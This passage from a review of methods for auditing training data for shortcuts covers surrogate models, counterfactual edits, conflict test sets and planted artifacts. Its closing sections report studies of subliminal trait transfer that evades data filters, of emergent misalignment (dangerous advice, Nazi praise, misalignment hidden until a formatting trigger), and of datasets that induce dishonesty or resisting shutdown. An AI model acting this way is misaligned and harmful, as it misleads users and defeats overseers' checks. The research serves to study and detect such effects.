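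Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn, so models need less data to switch to them. They did not test this, but it fits Lovering and colleagues' finding that language models sometimes use the target feature from the start.

Architecture also changes how much a feature's availability and predictiveness affect learning. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks. Each feature was a string of bits whose value depended on whether a hidden half of the bits contained an odd number of ones. Longer strings made a feature less available, and random errors made it less predictive. Transformers handled errors better than MLPs did but handled longer strings worse.

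In one experiment, the input combined a perfect feature with five short ones that were each right 60% of the time. When trained on 8,000 examples, MLPs and transformers both generally failed to use the perfect feature once it was 10 bits or longer. Drawing fresh examples at every step helped the MLPs but often made the transformers worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the difference isn't due to architecture alone.

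Some architectures cannot learn a given artifact. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes images of digits with a white patch in the bottom left corner if the digit is even and in the bottom right if it is odd. An MLP learned to use the patch's position, but a Deep Sets model could not, because its output doesn't depend on where the patch is. A surrogate with the patch's position as an input would have revealed the same artifact whichever model was trained on the data.

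### Large pretrained models

Results since 2025 show that large models still learn simple correlations. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. It examines Tülu 3, a family of language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same example conversations. In that data, replies to the phrase "Write a Python function" tended to omit an introduction such as "Sure, here is the code". Replies in Malay or Indonesian were short, and a character's backstory in the prompt appeared with a particular format for mathematical solutions. All three models learned these habits, the smallest most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

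The comparison covers three patterns that the researchers had already found, so it shows that scale doesn't prevent transfer but doesn't measure how often transfer happens. The patterns were also habits of style, and the data may have contained no better predictor of them. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model could use a correct rule instead of the artifact.

Two other studies found similar weaknesses. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that stronger spurious correlations in training data made models recall fewer facts and less often indicate when they lacked an answer. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million, though even the larger ones are small by current standards. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 spurious patterns to test 15 large models that answer questions about images, and even the best models often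 relied on the patterns. Training on synthetic examples reduced the problem, including for patterns not in those examples, but lowered overall performance.

*Belief-Sim* (2026) found much weaker effects in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models trained to predict people's susceptibility to misinformation. The researchers removed or altered a shortcut feature in the input and counted how often the predicted label changed. It almost never changed when they trained only the output head, the part that turns the model's internal activity into a label. When they trained all of Qwen, it changed in 11% of cases on one dataset. Training fewer weights may limit what a model picks up from a dataset. A low count can also be misleading, because a model may get the same information from a related feature that nobody removed.

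An auditor can estimate what a large model will learn early without training it. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) trains a small model for a short time to separate examples with an easily learned feature from harder ones. It does this to give the harder examples more weight in training, but an auditor could use the same division. If examples that carry the artifact are unusually common among the easy ones, that kind of model can probably learn the artifact easily. The small model may still differ from the large one in which features it learns easily, especially if only the large one has extensive pretraining.

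### Conditions for and against transfer

The table can help auditors choose which findings to test first. Some conditions can be checked before training, but those on accuracy and calibration require a trained opaque model.

| Condition | Transfer is more likely if | Transfer is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the artifact | The opaque model receives it or can recover it from other inputs | The inputs or architecture hide it |
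| Size of the affected group | The artifact affects a large share of the data | It affects a few percent or less |
| Accuracy | Both models are close to the best possible error | The opaque model is much more accurate and may override the artifact |
| Group averages | Both models are calibrated on the group and on narrower groups within it | The opaque model's average is far from the recorded rate |
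| Correlated inputs | No other input carries the same information | A near-copy exists, in which case the whole set of inputs needs testing |
| Complexity | One word, one column or the length of a text is enough | The artifact depends on many inputs together |
| Availability | The artifact is prominent or appears in several inputs | The opaque model has to extract it from a faint signal |
| Competing features | Nothing else predicts the label as easily | A pretrained model can extract the intended feature more easily |
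| Counterexamples | The artifact nearly always accompanies the same label | Many training examples pair it with another label |
| Amount of data | There are too few examples for the network to learn the intended rule | There are enough to make a more accurate rule worthwhile |
| Extent of training | Training changes all of the model's weights | Training changes only the output head |
| Cases in use | They resemble the training data | They are rare or absent in training, so neither model's behaviour there is predictable |

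## Testing whether the opaque model learned it

Group size, availability and the other conditions only make transfer more or less likely, so an auditor has to examine the opaque model to find out whether it has learned an artifact. The tests range in effort from analyzing a file of the model's predictions to running several rounds of training.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Meaning of a positive result | Meaning of a negative result |
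|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the transparent model to the opaque model's predictions | Predictions on existing data | The predictions vary with the cue, or with something unrecorded that accompanies it | The cue isn't needed to reproduce these predictions, though rare cases may differ |
| Change the suspect input | The ability to run the model on edited examples | The model responds to that input | The model may get the same information from another input |
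| Use a balanced or conflict test set | Labelled examples selected or written for the purpose | The model relied on the cue, unless the new examples are harder for other reasons | The cue wasn't a main source of accuracy, but unrecorded cues may remain |
| Retrain without the cue | The training data and computing power | Nothing else in the data could fully replace the cue | A substitute exists, and the original model may still have used the cue |
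| Plant a known artifact | Several training runs | The chosen test can detect artifacts of that kind and strength | A negative result from the chosen test means little |

### Refitting the transparent model

A model surrogate uses the same records, inputs and class of transparent model as the data surrogate, but is fitted to the opaque model's predictions instead of the dataset's labels. If the artifact appears in both surrogates, the opaque model has probably learned it.

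Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed this comparison for risk scores whose owners don't let outsiders run the model. The auditor needs a table of people with their inputs, scores and true outcomes. The procedure is:

1. Check that the score rises in a straight line with the log odds of the outcome, and transform it if it doesn't. Otherwise the two surrogates would be on different scales.
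2. Fit one GAM to the scores and another to the outcomes, using the same people and inputs.
3. For each input, subtract the outcome curve from the score curve.
4. Repeat the fitting on many resamples to see how much the difference varies.

If s and o are the average heights of the two curves at some value of an input, the 95% confidence interval for their difference is

s − o ± 1.96 × √(Var(s) + Var(o) − 2 × Cov(s, o))

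The covariance matters because both GAMs use data on the same people, so an unusual sample can shift both curves together. A positive difference means the score assigns more risk than the outcomes justify. The interval applies to one value at a time, so an auditor who scans a whole curve should expect a few differences to look significant by chance.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose formulas they knew. One score estimates whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for sights or sounds of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. The GAM, fitted to 126,457 stops with 40 inputs, recovered these three weights and gave every other input a weight of zero.

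The second check used a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The department had released 16 inputs and said that the score used only eight of them. The GAM fitted to the scores had almost flat curves for the other eight, which included race and sex. The GAM fitted to the outcomes showed patterns in those inputs. An auditor who had looked only at the outcomes and assumed that the score had learned the same patterns would have been wrong. Average scores can still differ by race through the inputs that the score uses.

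Tan and colleagues then examined two scores with undisclosed formulas. For COMPAS, the score and outcome curves matched on the number of prior offences and on most ages. They differed at 18 and 19, where the score curve showed low risk and the outcome curve did not, but only 3% of the defendants were between 18 and 20, so this result rests on few people. The score curves also put Black defendants and women at higher risk than the outcomes justified, and white defendants at lower risk.

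Transfer can also be partial. For loans from Lending Club, an online lender, the outcome model showed a higher risk of default among borrowers who had a mortgage in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the American housing crisis. This pattern was much weaker in the company's score. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have updated its score slowly.

### Inputs that the auditor doesn't have

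A serious weakness of the COMPAS comparison is that the public data contain only some of the score's inputs. The GAM's typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A linear model and a random forest did no better, and adding data on 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so the choice of surrogate and the amount of data probably don't explain the error.

Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing inputs. If the opaque model uses a helpful input that the auditor lacks, both surrogates should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two sets of errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores.

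If a surrogate lacks some of the opaque model's inputs, its curves for the remaining inputs can be distorted. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, note that COMPAS uses 137 variables, including answers to questions about work and money. If those answers vary with age or race, and the surrogate doesn't include them, their effect will appear in its curves for age or race. Rudin and her colleagues tried to isolate the age term by plotting the lowest score given at each age. According to the COMPAS developer's documentation, only the age inputs can lower a score, so the lowest scores should belong to people with no other risk factors and show the age term alone. Those scores formed a bent line, although the documentation described a straight one.

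After subtracting the estimated age term, they predicted the rest of the score with and without race. Adding race reduced the error of boosted trees only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race beyond age and criminal history. That conclusion relies on assumptions about a secret formula, and the small improvement could also reflect a small race effect. Still, the analysis shows that an accurate surrogate can use race even if the opaque model doesn't, because a surrogate without race may fit almost as well. An auditor who works for the model's developer can avoid this problem by using all of the model's inputs.

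### Fidelity

Fidelity measures how closely a model surrogate reproduces the opaque model's predictions:

fidelity = average of L(B(x), E(x)) over the examples

B is the opaque model, E is the surrogate, and L is a measure of agreement, such as 1 when they give the same answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy instead compares a model with the true labels. If fidelity is low, the surrogate's curves describe only part of what the opaque model does. On the Chicago data, for example, a random forest reproduced the scores with a typical error of 14 points on a 500-point scale, compared with 17 for the GAM, so the score had some structure that the GAM did not capture.

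A surrogate with high average fidelity can still have poor fidelity for one group. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) fitted GAMs and small trees to neural networks trained on four datasets. One network predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. The GAM agreed with that network 13.5 percentage points less often for the worst-served racial group than for students overall, and the tree agreed 11.5 points less often. On the other three datasets, the largest shortfall was 1.2 points.

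Balagopalan and colleagues also prove how such errors affect an audit for unfairness. Let the gap be a model's average prediction for group 1 minus its average for group 0. Then

gap of surrogate − gap of opaque model = average of (E − B) in group 1 − average of (E − B) in group 0

Suppose a network's average predicted risk is 30% for one group and 20% for another, while the surrogate's averages are 27% and 23%. The surrogate is off by only 3 points for each group, but it shrinks the gap between them from 10 points to 4. If the groups are the same size, the errors cancel and the surrogate's overall average matches the network's. An auditor should therefore calculate the surrogate's average error separately for every group that the artifact might affect. People can also exploit this weakness to hide unfairness. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021)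 shows that an unfair opaque model can have a high-fidelity surrogate that makes it look fairer.

### A label computed from an input

In one medical example, a finding carried over almost exactly to the opaque model. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, studied records of 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim, Germany. The label was the liver part of SOFA, a scoring system for organ failure. Doctors calculate it entirely from bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. The score starts at 0 and rises by one point as bilirubin exceeds each of 1.2, 1.9, 5.9 and 11.9 mg/dl. Bilirubin was also among the 43 inputs.

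Their method searches for inputs that define the label. It first looks for the simplest GAM that fits almost perfectly, then adds the other candidate inputs and checks whether their curves become flat. They measure fit as

fit = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average label)

A GAM using only bilirubin had a fit of 100%, and its curve had steps at the official thresholds. Without bilirubin, a GAM using four other blood measurements had a fit of only 26%. Adding bilirubin back flattened the curves for those four measurements.

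They then trained a neural network on all 43 inputs, and it labelled 97% of the test records correctly. A GAM fitted to the network's predictions had a fit of 99% using bilirubin alone and 40% without bilirubin. The bilirubin curve again resembled the official definition. The network had learned the scoring formula that the data surrogate revealed.

Bilirubin is a legitimate input for calculating the score, but the network learned only a formula that doctors already had, so it doesn't help when nobody has measured bilirubin. The same problem could affect many models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hagmann and colleagues cite a review in which 21 of 22 studies created their sepsis labels with rules of this kind.

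Sepsis also gave them a case where the method missed a defining input. Their label required both a suspected infection and a total SOFA score of at least 2. A GAM with suspected infection alone had a fit of 98%, and when they added the SOFA score, its curve was flat. Only 522 of the 28,122 records with an infection had a SOFA score below 2, so infection alone gave the right label for the other 98%, and the second condition made almost no difference.

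The GAM in this case was fitted to the labels, but refitting it to a network's predictions could fail in the same way. A flat curve means an input isn't needed to reproduce the predictions on the available records. A hospital with many mild infections might see very different results from the same network. To check, the auditor can examine the 522 records separately, since they are the only ones that distinguish infection from sepsis.

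### Changing the input

If the auditor can run the opaque model, the next test is to change the cue and leave everything else alone. For a model f and two values of the cue, a and b, the average effect is

average over examples of [f(x with cue = a) − f(x with cue = b)]

The auditor should also record how many individual predictions rise and how many fall, because opposite changes cancel out in the average. Tan and colleagues did this for a network trained on credit data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. The network's predictions should have fallen as the time since a person last opened an account increased, but the GAM fitted to the network showed them rising. The researchers set that input to a range of values for every record and ran the network again. The predictions rose for 70% of the records, which confirmed the general pattern but showed that it didn't apply to everyone.

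Hagmann and colleagues hid bilirubin from their trained network by replacing every value with the average. The network still had the other 42 inputs, but it now predicted 0 for 99.7% of records. Accuracy fell from 97% to 76.3%, roughly the share of test records whose true score was 0.

Removing a cue can understate how much a model relies on it. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the researchers trained BERT to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some reviews included a rating such as "8/10", which gives the answer away. On 100 test reviews that contained ratings, the researchers tried three edits:

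| Edit | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Delete the rating | 9% |
| Replace the rating with 10 minus its value | 34% |
| Give positive reviews a 1 and negative reviews a 10 | 38% |

The model could usually predict the answer correctly from the rest of the review when the rating was missing, but it often followed a misleading rating. An auditor who had only deleted ratings would have greatly underestimated how much the model relied on them.

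An auditor can also miss a shortcut by changing only one of two inputs that carry the same information, such as asthma and inhaler prescriptions. The auditor has to change both, while avoiding combinations so unusual that the network's response to them means little.

In images, the cue has no column to edit, and the auditor may not know where it is. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) starts from attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. The method adds up these contributions by region, ranks the regions, and tests whether the rankings from three related models correlate. This gives a p-value for a suspected shortcut and shows which regions are involved, without anyone marking the shortcut first. Because attribution maps are estimates, a sensible follow-up would be to cover or alter those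 regions and rerun the model.

### Balancing the test set

Some cues are too diffuse to edit. For example, X-rays from different scanners may differ in brightness, sharpness and dozens of other ways. The auditor can instead select test examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) did this with X-rays from a New York hospital system. A model given only hospital variables, such as the scanner, department and order priority, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. An image classifier given only the X-ray scored 0.78. Image features also identified the scanner model almost perfectly, so the classifier might have been using the scanner to predict fractures.

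To find out, they kept the 207 test images with fractures and, for each one, selected the unused fracture-free image whose recorded variables were most similar.

| How they chose the fracture-free images | AUC of the image classifier |
|---|---|
| All test images, no selection | 0.78 |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
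| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier was no better than guessing. The random selection shows that the smaller test set didn't cause this result. Matching on age and sex alone, a common precaution, would have missed the problem.

Some of the lost accuracy had come from legitimate information. Older people and people who have just fallen are more likely to have a broken hip, and matching removes that information along with the artifacts. The classifier's design may also have encouraged the shortcut. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs to turn each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, then reduced these to the ten combinations that varied most between images. They trained only a logistic regression on those ten. The model of scanner was the best predictor of eight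 of the ten, so the classifier had little else to learn from.

They repeated the test on a network that Gale and colleagues had trained on Australian X-rays. Its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly selected and matched images. It had about twice as many training images as the first network and used much higher-resolution views of the hip. The Australian records contained fewer variables to match on, so a shortcut based on an unrecorded variable could have survived. Still, a network gains less from using the scanner as a cue when the images show the fracture clearly.

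### Looking for examples that contradict the cue

A balanced test set removes the link between cue and label, while a conflict test set reverses it. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, built one for VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photographs, by letting a program find the cues:

1. Represent each training example as a list of the words in the question, the objects that a detector found in the photograph, and the answer.
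2. Find combinations of words and objects that occur together at least about eight times.
3. Turn each combination into a rule if it predicts the same answer at least 30% of the time, and remove redundant rules.
4. Apply the rules to the validation set, and collect the examples for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer.

One rule answers "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the matching training examples, but it fails when the photograph contains a racket and the question is about people playing soccer on a field in the background. The program found about 1.1 million rules, too many for anyone to read, though a person can read and check any one of them. Roughly 90% of the rules combined words with objects.

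The table shows the percentage of correct answers. An example is "easy" if at least one rule gives the right answer. UpDown and VilBERT are neural networks that receive both the question and the photograph.

| Model | All examples | 63,298 counterexamples | 147,681 easy examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier built from the rules | 42.3 | 0.0 | 61.1 |
| Network given only the question | 44.1 | 11.6 | 58.6 |
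| UpDown | 63.5 | 33.9 | 76.7 |
| VilBERT | 67.8 | 39.2 | 80.5 |

Dancette and colleagues conclude that the networks exploit these shortcuts. The drop on counterexamples is suggestive, but it has the same weakness as the Easy and Hard split of SNLI. Counterexamples contain fewer yes-or-no questions and more unusual ones, so they would probably be harder even for a model that used no shortcuts. Both networks also score far above zero on counterexamples, whereas a model that only followed the rules would get them all wrong.

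The networks' wrong answers are better evidence. Dancette and colleagues compared each rule's answers with the networks' answers. One rule says "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the photograph contains a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation examples and was wrong on four. Both networks gave the rule's answer on all 31, including those four. If those four questions were merely difficult, the networks would have been more likely to give a variety of wrong answers. However, the researchers picked this rule from a very large number because the networks agreed with it perfectly, and some other rules on their list applied to only three to ten validation examples. A fairer measure would be how often the networks' wrong answers match a rule's answer across all the counterexamples.

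Difficulty alone also doesn't easily explain a score well below chance, which is why the reversed TruthfulQA pairs gave clear evidence against some of the classifiers.

Another dataset for the same task won't necessarily serve as a conflict set. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined datasets that researchers use to test whether question-answering models trained on SQuAD work on other data. Models trained on any of them except AdversarialQA and NewsQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts at least as much as a model trained on SQuAD did. Those datasets evidently share the shortcuts, so a model could score well on them by using the suspected cue.

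The auditor therefore has to choose examples by the cue itself. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes a partial-input baseline that could help with benchmarks that combine text and images. The baseline is trained on the text of some test questions, then applied to the rest to score how well each answer can be predicted from the text alone. Questions that the baseline gets confidently wrong would be good candidates for a conflict set.

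### Retraining without the cue

Retraining without the cue shows what a model learns from the remaining inputs. Hagmann and colleagues trained a second network on every input except bilirubin. Its accuracy was 76%, about the same as always predicting a score of 0, so the other measurements couldn't replace bilirubin even when the network was trained only on them. A GAM fitted to the network's predictions had a fit of 39% with bilirubin and 34% without, so bilirubin no longer dominated.

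If accuracy had stayed at 97%, the result would have been harder to interpret. It would have shown that other inputs could supply the same information, but the first network might still have used bilirubin, just as the additive model of COMPAS used race even though it hardly needed to. To learn more, the auditor can compare the two networks' predictions for the people most affected by the cue.

Two networks trained on identical data also differ a little by chance, so it helps to train several with the cue and several without, then check whether the difference between the two sets is larger than the variation within each. For preference data, an auditor can compare the language model before and after training, as Bhalla and colleagues did to check their predictions about DPO.

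### Planting a known artifact

A test that finds nothing may be too weak. The auditor can measure its strength by adding an artifact to the training data, retraining the opaque model, and seeing whether the test detects the artifact.

Tan and colleagues tried this with a dataset of bicycle rentals. They added 1 to the rental label whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, then trained a new network on the altered data. A GAM fitted to the network's predictions showed a bump in that range. The bump covered a wide band of a single input, so the method might still miss a rare or complicated artifact.

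The planted artifact should be about as common and as predictive as the suspected one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) added watermarks to different shares of the training images and tested each network on clean and watermarked copies of the same pictures. The networks relied heavily on the watermark only as it became more predictive. A test that detects reliance on a watermark found in nearly every image of one class may therefore miss reliance on a weaker cue.

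A good test should also stay negative when the model hasn't learned the cue. *ICON decomposition* (2026) checks for both kinds of error. Its method estimates how much a named concept contributes to a network's predictions at each layer. The researchers planted a microscope artifact in images of skin lesions so that it became a shortcut for melanoma. The artifact's estimated importance rose as the network relied on it more. They then added a timestamp, which the network hadn't learned as a cue, to the audit images and increased its correlation with the artifact. Even at a correlation of 0.95, the timestamp's estimated importance stayed near zero.

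An auditor can run a similar check on tables by adding a column that resembles the suspected cue but that the opaque model never receives, then refitting the transparent model to the opaque model's predictions. If the new column gets a clear curve, the refit can't distinguish the cue from columns that resemble it. The eight unused inputs in the Chicago data served much the same purpose.

For the pneumonia records, an auditor could invent a yes-or-no entry, mark it "yes" for a random group of patients as large as the asthma group, and relabel about 18% of the deaths in that random group as survivals. This would lower the group's risk of death from 11% to 9%, a drop about the same size as the asthma effect. The auditor would then retrain the network with this entry as an input and refit the GAM to the network's new predictions. If the GAM shows no effect for the invented entry, a flat curve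 for asthma would not be evidence that the network had not learned the asthma effect.

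## What the audit misses and what it flags wrongly

Some patterns don't show up in a transparent model, even when the auditor fits it well and reads it carefully, but an opaque model may still learn them. Auditors also flag patterns that are harmless or that the opaque model never uses.

### Patterns that need two inputs at once

Suppose two hospitals record the same test result with opposite codes, and the label is whether the patient is ill. Each hospital supplies half of the records, and half of its patients are ill.

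| Hospital | Code | Share of records | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 25% | All |
| A | 0 | 25% | None |
| B | 1 | 25% | None |
| B | 0 | 25% | All |

This pattern is an exclusive or (XOR). Half of the patients with code 1 are ill, as are half of those with code 0. Half of the patients at each hospital are also ill, so neither the code nor the hospital predicts illness on its own.

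Adding the two curves doesn't help. If f is the curve for the hospital and g the curve for the code, an additive model would need high scores for f(A) + g(1) and f(B) + g(0), and low scores for f(A) + g(0) and f(B) + g(1). But the two scores that need to be high have the same sum as the two that need to be low, f(A) + f(B) + g(0) + g(1). The best fit on log loss is therefore two flat curves that predict 50% for everyone. A small neural network can learn the combination and classify every record correctly.

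A heat map of hospital and code would make the pattern obvious. Caruana and colleagues' method for choosing pairs should find it, because it scores the two inputs together. A tree program that picks one split at a time may stop immediately, because splitting on either input alone doesn't reduce the error. A search for the best whole tree would find the four groups.

If the hospitals also swapped their codes halfway through the study, decoding the label would take three inputs, and every heat map could be flat too. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia records form 15,180 sets of three and 163,185 sets of four, far too many to draw.

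Real data are rarely so evenly balanced. If hospital A supplied 60% of the records, 60% of patients with code 1 would be ill, and the curve for the code would show a modest effect. If boosted trees that can combine inputs freely are much more accurate than the additive model, that is another clue that the additive model is missing something, and a search for sparse trees may reveal it.

### Features missing from the vocabulary

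Partial-input baselines have the same weakness. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrated it by adding one of three code words to each SNLI premise and one of three others to each hypothesis. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. The other six combinations followed the same pattern, so one code word alone gave no information about the label. In a version that contained only the code words, no partial-input baseline could beat guessing, but a model that saw both words could score 100%.

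They also found a natural example. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% with both sentences. It scored 74.6% with the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

In one of these examples, the extra noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". The classifier correctly chose contradiction, and the most similar training examples paired people smiling at a camera with hypotheses about crying. Some of this may be sensible guesswork, since people tend to smile for photographs, but a person wouldn't say that "camera" contradicts a crying boy. The experiment doesn't show whether BERT uses such cues when it has the whole premise.

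A logistic regression on the words of the hypothesis can't show this pattern, because it has no input for the premise's last noun. Adding that input wouldn't be enough, since the meaning of "camera" depends on the hypothesis. The auditor would need an input for each combination of noun and hypothesis word, similar to the combinations of words and objects that Dancette and colleagues searched for in questions about photographs.

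Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, as a warning about filtering. Its creators selected wrong answer options that a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers could not detect, but BERT solved the dataset easily when given the full input.

### Patterns too rare to affect the fit

Networks can learn a pattern from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a mark or a fixed pattern of noise to a few training images from one class, such as handwritten zeros. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the probability the network assigned to that class rose by more than 10 percentage points.

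For the strongest noise pattern, the count rose significantly when three of the 50,000 or more training images contained it, and sometimes when only one did. This happened on three datasets, for both classes tested on each. Small marks in one corner generally had less effect than noise spread across the image. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, so a standard test would have missed the problem.

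Yang and colleagues tested only networks, but such a pattern would also be hard to find with transparent models. The penalty on each leaf would keep it out of a sparse tree. Gardner and colleagues' test for single words doesn't help much either. If a word occurs three times in a dataset with two equally common labels, and always with the same label, its z-statistic is only 1.7. An unpenalised logistic regression with a column for the pattern would give it an enormous weight with very wide error bars.

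For the same reason, Hagmann and colleagues' GAM missed an input that helped define sepsis. An auditor who suspects a specific rare pattern should search the records for it directly.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

An auditor with the right inputs and enough examples could find any of the patterns above without knowing which model will train on the data. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, depends on the model. In their main experiment, a language model passed on a liking for an animal through lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it in these steps:

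1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Train a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

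In one set of runs, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues also used language models to look for the trait in filtered data, but the models could not reliably find it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment from numbers to seven other tasks. Animal preferences still reached the student after the researchers filtered the data with fixed rules and with GPT-4.1.

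A transparent model might detect that one teacher uses certain digits slightly more often than another, but a reader couldn't infer from those digits that the student will start to prefer wolves.

Subliminal learning mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a nearly constant direction, as a steering vector would. That shift also changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift. Adding the student's shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced much of the preference for the animal, and cancelling the shift in the student removed more than half of the preference.

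Different base models represent animals and numbers differently, so the shift that explains one model's numbers doesn't explain another's. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo towards a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same trait. A dataset can therefore teach one model to love wolves and have no such effect on another. A data surrogate gives the same result in both cases because the auditor fits it without using either model.

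It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard instructions it had seen during training.

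Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training such as LoRA. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, though OpenAI does not disclose how its finetuning service works. Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves a student towards the teacher if the two share the same starting weights. The proof doesn't guarantee a visible change in behaviour, so it is compatible with the failures to find subliminal learning.

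Even an auditor who knows the teacher's trait can't be sure what the student will learn. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a similar trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

### Narrow data with broad effects

An auditor can see the pattern in a dataset and still fail to predict how training on it will change a model, as happens in emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws, which the users had not requested and the answers did not mention. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting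 results, compared with 6% on 48 questions registered in advance.

An auditor who compared this dataset with ordinary programming answers would easily find the insecure code. That finding justifies removing the data, but the auditor could not predict the broader change from it. The same kind of code can have different effects depending on the request. When users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes, Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later reported it in GPT-4.1 trained on that data, but only when test prompts resembled the training prompts.

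The effect also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure versions of the code. They compared the two versions of each model on 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about how to respond to a betrayal. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly worse after insecure training in both repetitions.

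*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a decline in all four models tested. Its two open models also had more than 200 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Side effects also depend on how long the model trains. In the runs that eventually became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the last saved version without significant misalignment had, on average, already learned 93% of the coding task. Two developers could therefore train the same model on the same data and see different side effects because one stopped earlier.

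Mixing harmless data into the training set can hide misalignment from ordinary tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the prompt told it to format the answer as a Python string. They saw some misalignment of this kind even with 5% insecure code.

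*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from commercial development in which Anthropic found that a dataset for teaching business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. To study such cases in bulk, Ye and colleagues used algorithms to search for datasets that look ordinary but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. The search produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. One contains everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated, distressed apologies.

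Machine-learning researchers then read some of the datasets and chose the behaviour they thought each would cause. In 63% of trials, the 21 who passed an attention check chose a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets cause several of the eight behaviours. The best language model was right in 86% of trials. Its lead is partly misleading, because when it missed the intended behaviour, its answer was usually "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused.

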